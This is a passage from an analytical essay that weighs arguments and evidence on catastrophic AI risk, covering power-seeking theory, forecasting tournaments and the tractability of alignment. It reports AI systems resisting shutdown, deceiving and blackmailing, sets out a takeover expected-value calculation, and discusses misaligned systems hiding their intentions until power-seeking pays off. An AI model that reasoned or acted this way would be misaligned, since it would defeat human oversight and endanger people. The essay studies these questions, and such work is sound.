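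That partly answers Thorstad's complaint about random values, since training would already have ruled out many goals. But a prediction still depends on how likely training is to produce each remaining goal, and on how far an agent would go to avoid shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly finds that the informal argument from instrumental convergence gives little support to fears of catastrophic resistance to shutdown until someone states and defends much stronger premises.

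### When almost any goal would favour taking power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the original idea than Thorstad does. He assumes only that an agent wants something and chooses whatever it expects to serve that best. If one choice leaves open everything that another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to take it. If the choice improves the agent's prospects in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to take it. The agent may also give something up or accept some risk to gain that improvement.

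Real choices are rarely so neat, because gaining one ability often means giving up another. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between two abilities. A veto would let it rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. A boost would let it raise any one outcome to a 25 per cent chance, with each of the others at about 8 per cent. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest prefers the veto, because the boost would leave about an 8 per cent chance of the outcome it dreads. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a 25 per cent chance instead of about 11 per cent. Neither ability is better for every goal, so nobody can predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

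The difficulty mostly disappears when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would help with nearly every goal. Tarsney thinks most agents would be tempted to seek it unless they already expected things to go very well or would have to give up a great deal to try.

A simple calculation shows how much those exceptions matter. Suppose a successful takeover would give an agent its best outcome, worth 1, and a failed attempt would be worth 0. An agent that expects 0.3 from cooperating with people gains by making the attempt if its chance of success is above 30 per cent, while one that expects 0.95 needs a chance above 95 per cent. This assumes that the agent has no objection to taking over as such, so the point about the bank applies here too. Tarsney replies that someone who knows nothing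 about an agent has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it. But developers know something about the systems they train, and he doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

Tarsney also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If several friends order a pizza together and each would happily accept any topping the others suggested, each can get whatever pizza he wants. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. That describes a superintelligence with seriously misaligned goals quite well. But in a world of many competing AI systems and institutions, where none could get near absolute power, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence would be much less useful for predicting what AI systems will do.

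### Amodei's objection and Mowshowitz's reply

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei objects to the pessimists' argument. As he describes it, developers train a model on a great variety of tasks, gaining power helps with many of them, and the model learns the general lesson that it should gain power. He calls this "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" that people mistake for proof. He bases his objection on more than a decade of work on AI, in which he has learned that neat stories about what models will learn are often wrong.

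He singles out one hidden assumption, that a model pursues a single narrow goal by whatever means work best. He thinks Anthropic's research suggests that models are more complicated. They absorb many humanlike motives and characters from the human writing used in pretraining. Later training mostly selects among these characters, but it can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so that the model doesn't have to work out the method from the goal alone.

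Amodei still regards misalignment as a real risk that will be hard to deal with, though he rejects the idea that it is inevitable "or even probable, from first principles". Models have already behaved in many ways that their developers didn't want, including deception and blackmail. He expects some of this behaviour to be persistent, coherent and destructive, and to become more dangerous as models become more capable. Besides seeking power, a model might imitate the rebellious machines it has read about in science fiction, conclude that humanity deserves to die for killing animals, or decide that it is playing a video game in which it has to eliminate the other players.

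The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accuses Amodei of attacking a position that nobody holds. He quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he used to describe a superintelligence that wanted only paperclips because one goal is easier to explain, and that one that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would act the same way. Mowshowitz adds that power is useful for any goal "it does not directly contradict". He accepts that today's models are psychologically complex, but thinks the complexity compensates for their limitations. As those limitations disappear, he expects a sufficiently advanced AI to act in whatever way best achieves its goals.

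Yudkowsky is right that the number of goals makes little difference, but their content matters. A hundred goals about paperclips, staples and clocks lead to much the same outcome as one. A goal of leaving people in charge of their own future is different, because taking over would defeat it. Mowshowitz already allows for this in his qualification about goals that power contradicts, so he and Amodei disagree about whether training can give such a goal enough weight, and whether it would last as the system became more capable. Mowshowitz supports his answer by comparing AI to people who become very advanced in a particular field. The comparison isn't much help, since a chess grandmaster makes fewer mistakes than a beginner but is not obviously more willing to cheat.

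### Does training for success produce ruthless systems?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a more detailed reason to expect that such a goal would not last. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), he begins with the premise that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could found a company and run it for years, or invent a new branch of science. Random actions would practically never achieve either, so something has to explain how the system finds the right ones.

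Byrnes thinks only two explanations of how an AI system could know what to do work in practice. The system may imitate people who already know. Otherwise it must pursue certain outcomes by searching for actions that bring them about, which he calls consequentialism. Such a search uses any means that work, unless the designers find a way to prevent it. The system might drug a person if it is told that his happiness is good, or learn only to avoid getting caught if it is told that lying is bad. Byrnes says that anyone who built such systems in the 2010s will have seen this happen. The main method then, before language models took over the field, was reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results.

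He agrees that today's language models are not ruthless. He thinks they get nearly all their ability from imitating people, most of whom aren't ruthless either. But he doesn't think imitation can take AI far beyond what people already know. To reach superintelligence, he argues, developers would have to make language models depend on the search for outcomes, or replace them with another kind of system that does. Either change would make AI ruthless unless somebody first invented a way to avoid it.

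Human beings are an obvious counterexample. They pursue outcomes, they built all of science and industry without anyone to imitate, and most of them care about others. Byrnes attributes this care to social instincts that evolution gave them, and says nobody knows how to give an AI system the equivalent. Developers now add more and more reinforcement learning to models that began by imitating people. Some of Byrnes's readers thought he had too quickly dismissed the possibility that this might produce a system that pursues outcomes and keeps roughly human aims. Models built this way have already gone beyond human work in parts of mathematics, which suggests either that imitation reaches further than Byrnes expected or that some training for results is compatible with restraint. But success in mathematics is weak evidence of restraint, because seizing power would rarely help a system prove a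 theorem.

Alparslan and Tanwisuth (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for the effect directly. They measured how often the language model OLMo-3 showed instrumental behaviour, which includes self-preservation, acquiring resources, deception and resisting oversight. They did this at successive stages of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model earns reward for answers that can be checked automatically. The rate was 25.0 per cent before this training, rose to 46.1 per cent after about 200 steps and then fell to 11.8 per cent by the end. In preliminary results for a larger version of the model, the rate also fell between start and finish, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent.

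If training for success always made models more ruthless, the rate should have kept rising. The early peak suggests that the effect can occur and that further training can reverse it, at least in this model, though the final rate was still 11.8 per cent. But the model tested is very different from the systems Byrnes has in mind, which would pursue goals in the real world for years.

So the claim that power would help with most goals holds up against the criticism, and Tarsney has shown fairly precisely how it is true. The claim that advanced AI will seize power by default is much less well supported. Neither the theorems nor the familiar examples of misalignment establish it, and Byrnes's argument for it depends on a forecast about how superintelligence will work.

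Thorstad wants evidence that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power to the point of catastrophe, but Carlsmith's argument requires only that some misaligned systems would seek it. Similarly, banks need vaults even though very few people rob them. Companies may run millions of copies of a single model, and Amodei warns that different companies train their models in similar ways, so the same fault could appear in many of them at once. Thorstad's criticism is therefore a strong objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, who treat catastrophe as almost certain, but a much weaker one to an estimate of 5 or 10 per cent. Byrnes himself says that people with estimates in that range, who he thinks include many Anthropic employees, don't expect ruthless superintelligence by default.

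### Can AI research speed itself up?

How much time people would have to catch such a system depends on recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, and that the current generation might be building the next one autonomously within a year or two. He compared the AI he expects to a country of geniuses in a data centre. Mowshowitz replied that such a country would immediately start improving itself, so it makes little sense to plan for several years in which its abilities stay the same.

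Thorstad had already attacked this step in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), a paper on the idea that self-improving AI would quickly become far more intelligent than people. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers use up the easy ones first. His main example is the semiconductor industry, which by 2014 needed about 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips as it had in the early 1970s. He also expects physical limits on chips and energy, as well as bottlenecks, since faster programming is of limited use to researchers who are waiting for an experiment to finish. He also points to fields such as chess, where exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance.

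Diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if they diminish quickly enough. If each round of improvement doubles the speed of AI research, progress accelerates as long as each round requires less than twice as much research as the last. If each round requires 1.5 times as much, it takes three-quarters as long as the one before. When the first takes 12 months, the second takes nine, and even an endless series would be over within 48 months, although physical limits would stop it sooner. If each round instead requires three times as much research as the last, the rounds take 12 months, then 18, then 27, and progress slows down.

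By this measure, the figure for chips is less discouraging than it looks. Density doubled about twenty times over the period, so each doubling needed only about 15 per cent more researchers than the last. If doubling chip density also doubled the speed of AI research, progress would accelerate rapidly. The evidence from chess gives reason to doubt that research would speed up that much, so the linear gains are a stronger objection than the scarcity of ideas.

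Some evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research comes from AI companies. Amodei says that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand almost all their coding to AI, and that this help is already making Anthropic's progress substantially faster. This is one executive's impression of his own company, so it doesn't show how large the gain is. It also concerns only programming, which is one part of AI research.

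Faster programming doesn't speed up research as a whole by the same amount, because of the bottlenecks that Thorstad describes. If programming took up half of a project's time and AI made it three times as fast, the whole project would go 1.5 times as fast. Even if programming took no time at all, the project would go only twice as fast unless AI also sped up the rest of the work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting their results.

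Amodei also leaves open how much harder each improvement in AI is to find than the one before. An intelligence explosion depends on this, and Thorstad's examples from chips and chess are only indirect evidence about it. A misaligned system might also have a reason to avoid building a successor. Instrumental convergence implies that agents try to preserve their goals, and a system that didn't know how to align its successor would risk building one with different goals.

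The evidence therefore supports part of what Hubinger fears. By Amodei's account, AI is already speeding up AI development, but that doesn't show that the process can run without people or that each round takes less time than the last. Even a constant speedup could cause trouble. If AI only doubled the pace of research, developers who would have had ten years to learn how to control more capable systems would have five.

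## Can the claim be tested, or its probability estimated?

Researchers can at least partly measure how much AI speeds up their own work. Testing in advance whether a superintelligence would disempower humanity seems much harder, and some critics conclude that the prediction isn't scientific.

### The charge that nothing could prove it wrong

The investor Marc Andreessen made this objection on Lex Fridman's podcast. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) breaks the reasoning of the podcast's guests into premises, and its September 2026 revision compares Andreessen's with Yudkowsky's. Andreessen defines a claim that has no testable hypothesis and can't be falsified as religious speculation. He adds that extraordinary claims, including the destruction of humanity by AI, require extraordinary proof. He also thinks it is contradictory to imagine a system that can destroy the world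 but that a coding error could derail, which is close to Thorstad's "wise fool" complaint. One of Yudkowsky's premises is that the critical moment comes when a system can deceive its operators, talk its way out of containment or get past security measures.

People could look for those events. The central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is also falsifiable, since it would be false if somebody built superintelligence with current techniques and people survived, so Andreessen is wrong that nothing could count against it. He is right, though, that nobody can safely run the decisive experiment, because it would kill everyone if the claim is true.

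El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, accepts that AI poses serious, observable risks, such as job losses, biased systems and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. He calls misaligned superintelligence and recursive self-improvement speculative because nobody has seen either. I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and El Louadi finds no instance in the sixty years since, which he thinks should make people more sceptical of a catastrophe in the near future.

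How much more sceptical we should be depends on how strongly the theory implied that an explosion would have happened by now. If someone thought the theory was as likely to be true as false, and it implied a 90 per cent chance of an explosion by 2025, seeing none should reduce their confidence from 50 to about 9 per cent. If it implied only a 10 per cent chance, their confidence should fall to about 47 per cent. Good was writing about a machine that could design machines better than people can. For nearly all of those sixty years no such machine existed, so most of them are weak evidence either way.

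El Louadi also says both that the speculative risks are unfalsifiable and that the evidence refutes each link in the argument. These claims conflict, because an argument that evidence can refute is falsifiable. He also notes that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose steeply. This trend is weak evidence, because scores can't exceed 100 per cent and gains must shrink as models approach full marks.

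His better evidence is that people, not models, had devised every major advance in AI design up to November 2025. This claim concerns one link, and later evidence could overturn it.

### Which links can anyone test?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) proposes replacing the question of whether AI will cause extinction with narrower ones that researchers can measure. These include how often overseers notice a particular dangerous behaviour, how often they can stop it once they have noticed it, and how often institutions recover from a given disruption. Detection should count only if people still have time to respond, and false alarms matter too.

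The same approach works for most of the argument for catastrophe:

| Link in the argument | What people can test now | What nobody can settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes capable enough | Which tasks it completes, and how much it speeds up research | Whether progress continues to superintelligence |
| Training produces unwanted goals | What existing models do in unfamiliar situations | Which goals a far more capable system would have |
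| The system seeks power | Whether models deceive people or resist shutdown in staged tests | What a system would do if it could actually take over |
| People fail to stop it | How often overseers detect and interrupt dangerous behaviour | Whether they could do so against a system more capable than they are |
| The loss is permanent | How well institutions recover from smaller failures | Whether humanity could ever regain control |

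The third row has the most awkward gap because, as Carlsmith warned, a misaligned system might behave well until seeking power was worth the risk. Bad behaviour is easier to interpret than good behaviour, since it refutes the claim that such behaviour never occurs, but it doesn't show that the behaviour would lead to catastrophe.

Truong and colleagues also found that the disputed questions differ in how far evidence could settle them. Experiments could directly address a few of them, such as what regulation achieves. Research can narrow the range of plausible answers about whether safeguards will work. They expect evidence to help little in deciding whether the danger is inherent in advanced AI or comes from human misuse.

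The study's first version compared 1,072 pairs of opposing arguments about extinction to find where each pair first diverged. They diverged over a claim about causes in 37 per cent of pairs, a forecast in 27 per cent, and a moral judgement in only about 1 per cent. Language models did most of the sorting, and podcast guests are not a representative sample, but the result suggests that the two sides want much the same future and disagree about how AI works.

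When an experiment is too dangerous, scientists can sometimes use a mathematical model instead. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a model would need in order to test the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, leads to human extinction. It couldn't treat "humans" or "harm" as simple labels, because the difficulty of defining them is part of the argument. Extinction would have to be a possible outcome, and the model's AI agent would need to be able to dismantle almost anything for resources. The agent would also need some way around its restrictions, such as copying itself or acting through people. The model's designers would have to be trying to represent the real world, at least roughly.

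Each condition makes the model more complicated. To prove anything with it, experts would also have to work out the agent's best strategy, which they can do for simple games but not for anything like the real world. Turner, for example, could prove his power-seeking theorem because his model leaves out most of what critics dispute. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the extinction claim is true, but they conclude that the danger, if it exists, might be "invisible to current scientific methods".

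### What experts and superforecasters predicted

People can still estimate the probability of something they can't test. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating a p(doom), so each figure, including Hubinger's, reflects one person's judgement about questions such as how difficult alignment is and how competent governments are.

To improve on individual guesses, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 in which 169 people estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats. The participants, described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, were experts on the various threats and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other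 people's forecasts more accurate.

The median expert gave a 3 per cent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent, according to the online reference Longterm Wiki. Months of structured debate did little to narrow this roughly eightfold gap.

The institute then ran a smaller exercise with people chosen because they disagreed, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). Eleven participants were worried about AI, and eleven were sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20 per cent in the worried group and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. Neither group moved much towards the other.

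The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find an AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics 30 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether the worst outcomes could happen this century.

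### How well have the forecasters done?

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions, including four about AI benchmarks. On average, experts had given the progress that occurred on those four a probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6 per cent, and superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

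The four results come from one field and aren't independent tests, since the same unexpected advance could explain several of them. They therefore don't establish that the experts are also right about extinction. In climate technology, forecasters expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

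The institute also compared each person's accuracy on the short-term questions with their views on long-term risk and found a correlation close to zero. Short-term accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer either estimate of extinction risk, 3 per cent or 0.38 per cent.

The superforecasters should probably still raise their estimate, because more capable systems have arrived sooner than they expected. How far they should raise it depends on why it was low. Carlsmith's total only about doubles if it is certain that people could build such systems and would want to. A similar adjustment would take the superforecasters from 0.38 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. They would have to change their minds about alignment or human incompetence to reach the experts' figure.

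Both groups have since come to expect more from AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports an April and May survey of a different panel. The survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

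The panel's shorter-term predictions already looked cautious. The experts' median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, the best AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. The superforecasters' median was 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on the same measure for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. These forecasts are about AI capabilities, so they don't replace the 2022 figures for extinction.

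### The moving dates of "AI 2027"

A forecast with a date is easier to prove wrong. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and AI research in 2027 and rapidly improves itself. In one of its endings, AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres. *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely date for fully autonomous coding, though some of its authors expected it later.

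By January 2026 they had revised their forecast to autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Kokotajlo said progress seemed "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. The new forecast gave no date for human extinction, which made its most alarming part harder to check.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023–2026* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their forecasts for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the team reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter. The update also describes a milestone called the "automated coder", which is AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

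*A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023–2026* found that nearly everyone it tracked moved their dates later in 2025, and that everyone who changed theirs between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something new, and a later date for superintelligence doesn't make it any safer, but these forecasters were probably reacting to the same few model releases, and perhaps to one another. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each had reached the date independently.

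### Should such figures guide policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the probability of human extinction by AI can't be reliably estimated. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they describe three ways to estimate a risk. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. The second is to calculate it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they use physics to work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. The third is personal judgement, which is all that is left for human extinction by AI because there are no past cases and no such theory. They argue that putting a number on that judgement makes it look more precise than it is, and that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on it.

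They add that a forecaster's record is weak evidence of his skill with very unlikely events. The Brier score, a common scoring method, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster says 3 per cent when the true chance of an event is 0.38 per cent, the error adds about 0.0007 to his score on average. Saying 60 per cent when the true chance is 50 adds 0.01, almost fifteen times as much. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers eightfold for years and still have an excellent record, and one who underestimated them could do equally well until a disaster happened.

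This is a strong objection to treating 3 per cent, or Hubinger's 10, as a measurement. The usual reply is that governments have to decide what to do with or without an estimate. A government that does nothing is acting as if the risk were too small to justify the cost of reducing it. A stated figure at least lets others see and challenge that assumption. Sienicki and Sienicki think a single probability can be informative if the forecaster also states the period, the outcome, the evidence and the assumptions about how people will use AI.

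How precise the estimate needs to be depends on the policy. A measure that would cut the probability of a catastrophe by a tenth, and would cost a thousandth as much as the catastrophe, is worth adopting if that probability is above 1 per cent. The experts' median estimate would justify it, but the superforecasters' would not. If the measure cost a tenth as much, the threshold would fall to 0.1 per cent, and both groups should support it.

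Narayanan and Kapoor also don't want governments to ignore the risk. They favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would do some good even if the danger proved negligible. A long halt to AI development is harder to defend this way, because it would give up many benefits and the case for it depends on the risk being fairly high. But even an exact probability wouldn't settle whether to adopt a halt, because the decision also depends on how much it would reduce the danger. If it reduced the danger by a twentieth instead of a tenth, the risk would have to be twice as high to justify giving up the same benefits.

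## What would it mean for the risk to be tractable?

A halt to AI development, or any other remedy, is worth its cost only if it would reduce the danger by enough. Organisations that advise people on where to give money or spend a career have a measure for this. 80,000 Hours, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, describes it as the fraction of a problem that people would expect to solve by doubling the resources devoted to it. More generally:

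```
tractability = share of the problem solved / proportional increase in resources
```

If doubling the effort spent on AI safety (a 100 per cent increase) removed a tenth of the risk, tractability would be 0.1, and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe would fall to 9 per cent. Tractability is measured against the proportional increase in effort, so the value of extra money also depends on current spending. At a tractability of 0.1, another $1 million a year removes a thousandth of the risk if current spending is $100 million, because it is a 1 per cent increase, and a hundredth if current spending is $10 million.

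According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, doubling the resources spent on an easy problem might reduce its damage by 10 to 100 per cent, but where progress is slow, doubling them might solve only another 1 per cent of the problem. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* takes 10 per cent per doubling as typical and argues that few problems worth considering are more than ten times less tractable than that. For a problem that intractable, even a 10 per cent chance of a solution would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources. The essay argues that the same increase in effort would give humanity far more than a 10 per cent chance of starting a colony on Mars.

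The main exceptions are problems that nobody knows how to begin. The mathematician Richard Hamming said his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to attack them. A commenter on the essay connects this to AI, quoting Rob Bensinger of MIRI as saying that the institute doesn't see "a promising angle of attack on the core problem". If MIRI is right, doubling the number of people doing today's kind of alignment research would achieve very little.

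Tractability doesn't depend on how large the risk is. An older essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, warns that current methods will fail on superhuman models because they rely on human supervision, and that researchers are not on track to replace them. It still calls alignment a solvable problem, so on this view the risk is high but tractable. A sceptic might put the risk at only 0.1 per cent but consider it almost intractable, because all of it comes from secret military projects that no outsider could find or influence.

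### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

The formula is difficult to apply to alignment because nobody knows how much effort a solution would take, even to within a factor of ten. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, developed a model for such cases. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) uses the model to define "tractability" mathematically.

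In a related essay, Cotton-Barratt contrasts building an economical fusion reactor with giving every child a laptop, which is hard but has a cost that people can estimate. He assumes that each problem has a threshold, *D*. Spending less than *D* achieves nothing, and spending *D* solves the whole problem. He intends the model for problems that need solving only once, mainly research questions but perhaps also political campaigns.

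Someone who can't say even roughly how large *D* is might reasonably start by treating every doubling of total effort as equally likely to reach it. If *x* is the lowest plausible difficulty and *y* the highest, the chance of success by the time people have spent *z* is:

```
chance of success = log(z / x) / log(y / x)
```

Suppose solving the problem takes somewhere between 1 and 1,024 units of effort, a range of ten doublings, and each doubling has a 10 per cent chance of being the one that suffices. Putting in 32 units, or five doublings, then gives a 50 per cent chance of success. But the first doubling takes one extra unit and the tenth takes 512, so each unit of early effort adds much more to the chance of success. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* cites an estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers. Starting from there, the first doubling would take another 300 people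 and the tenth more than 150,000.

These are the odds before anyone starts work. Once people have spent 32 units without success, they have ruled out half the range, so each of the five remaining doublings now has a 20 per cent chance of containing the solution. But Cotton-Barratt notes that some problems turn out to be impossible, so the last column below adds a 50 per cent chance, at the start, that no amount of effort would work.

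| Effort spent without success | Chance that the next doubling is enough, if a solution exists | The same chance, if there may be no solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 10% | 5% |
| 32 units | 20% | 6.7% |
| 256 units | 50% | 8.3% |
| 512 units | 100% | 9.1% |

The 100 per cent follows only from the assumption that the difficulty can't exceed 1,024 units, and nobody knows of such a limit for alignment. In the last column, failure is mostly evidence that there is no solution, the probability of which rises from 50 to 91 per cent by the time people have spent 512 units.

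Failure can also mean that researchers chose a bad approach to a problem that isn't especially hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a person who doesn't know which explanation is right. The person has a fixed amount of effort to divide among known approaches and can also look for new ones at a cost. Alignment researchers face the same uncertainty when a training method works less well than they hoped. Ten years of failure with one method would be weaker evidence that the problem is hard than ten years of failure with twenty.

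The number of times safety effort doubles before superintelligence arrives matters as much as the difficulty of the problem. If safety effort doubles every two years and superintelligence is ten years away, the simple model gives a 50 per cent chance of a solution in time. If AI research by AI shortens that to four years, the chance falls to 20 per cent. This is the case for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants a slower pace so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". But the extra time helps only if people use it to do more safety work.

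### Technical, organisational and political tractability

Finding a working method solves only the technical part of the problem. Every developer whose systems could cause a catastrophe then has to use it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example in which the technical part is trivial. Developers could avoid causing a catastrophe by building nothing more capable than the AI systems of 2010, but far too many people want better systems for this to happen.

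Dung and Mai use "safety tax" to mean the sacrifice, usually in performance, required to make a system safe. One of the designs they find most promising on paper is Scientist AI, which would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. They expect it to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so private companies will probably not build it for fear of falling behind. Public funding might remove that obstacle, but more alignment research wouldn't unless it made the design cheaper or more capable.

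A rough calculation shows why it matters where the effort goes. If there is a 60 per cent chance that researchers find a method that works, a 50 per cent chance that the leading companies then adopt it, and a 30 per cent chance that governments then get everyone else to do the same, the chance of all three is 9 per cent. Adding ten percentage points to the technical step raises the overall chance to 10.5 per cent, while adding ten to the political step raises it to 12 per cent. The political step is the better target unless those ten points are much harder to gain there.

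In the same discussion, commenters cite Luke Muehlhauser, who has funded work on AI governance, as saying that almost every intervention he examines is as likely to do harm as good. If he is right, doubling the effort would not reliably reduce the risk, even if every campaign succeeded in changing the law.

Amodei is more hopeful about companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, which encourages others to race towards superintelligence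 too. He points out that a company can still set an example from second place, as Amodei admits. He also considers Anthropic's own standards woefully inadequate, so he sees limited benefit in other companies copying them.

### Is the risk a roll of the dice?

In the same essay, Amodei argues that the risk is generally tractable because it depends on what developers and societies choose to do. He says that when he entered the field, he disagreed with people who imagined that building AI was like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed probability of disaster. For example, whether somebody can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on its safeguards. The risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He expects AI to be one of the best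 defences against careless or malicious AI, and says that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small".

Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that developers can make the risk much worse through mistakes, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones. But neither point shows that careful developers can make the risk from superintelligence small.

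Yudkowsky and Soares also think the risk can be reduced, though they argue that catastrophe is close to certain if anybody builds superintelligence with current techniques. MIRI says that extinction is the most likely outcome if anyone builds it soon by methods "remotely resembling" today's, and calls for a worldwide, enforced moratorium lasting as long as necessary. In another MIRI statement, its research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%", but only if governments make no aggressive response in the near term. That condition suggests they think such a response could lower the figure.

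So both sides think choices matter, but each is more hopeful about the kind of effort the other has largely given up on. Amodei believes companies can build advanced AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. MIRI doesn't expect a technical solution in time, so it relies on a political agreement that Amodei thinks the world can't reach. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, Amodei thinks *D* is within reach of present research, while MIRI thinks it is barely getting closer to *D*.

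This also explains why they disagree about slowing down. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says the driver needs to stop, because even at 50 the edge would still be hidden. The comparison works if developers would learn too little on the way to recognise the danger before they reached it. If slowing down gave them time to learn more about where the danger was, they might be able to stop later. Amodei is counting on this, but his essay gives little evidence for it.

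Karpf (2026) raises a different objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, about who gets to shape the outcome. He agrees with Amodei that nothing about AI's future is inevitable and that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he doubts that the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race. If Karpf is right, an argument that relies on developers making good choices overstates organisational tractability, because their incentives push them towards worse choices until somebody regulates them.

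### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive, and describe four possibilities. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. In a cultural plateau, people ban the research that would make it that powerful. In the alignment story, extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity. In the oversight story, some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable those systems.

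They treat the four as layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. A catastrophe happens only if every layer fails. Each layer has its own difficulty. Investment and recent progress are evidence against a technical plateau. A ban needs cooperation between competitors who would each gain by breaking it. Alignment might require only that AI be indifferent to people, but developers have little use for an indifferent system and would go back to working on one they could exploit.

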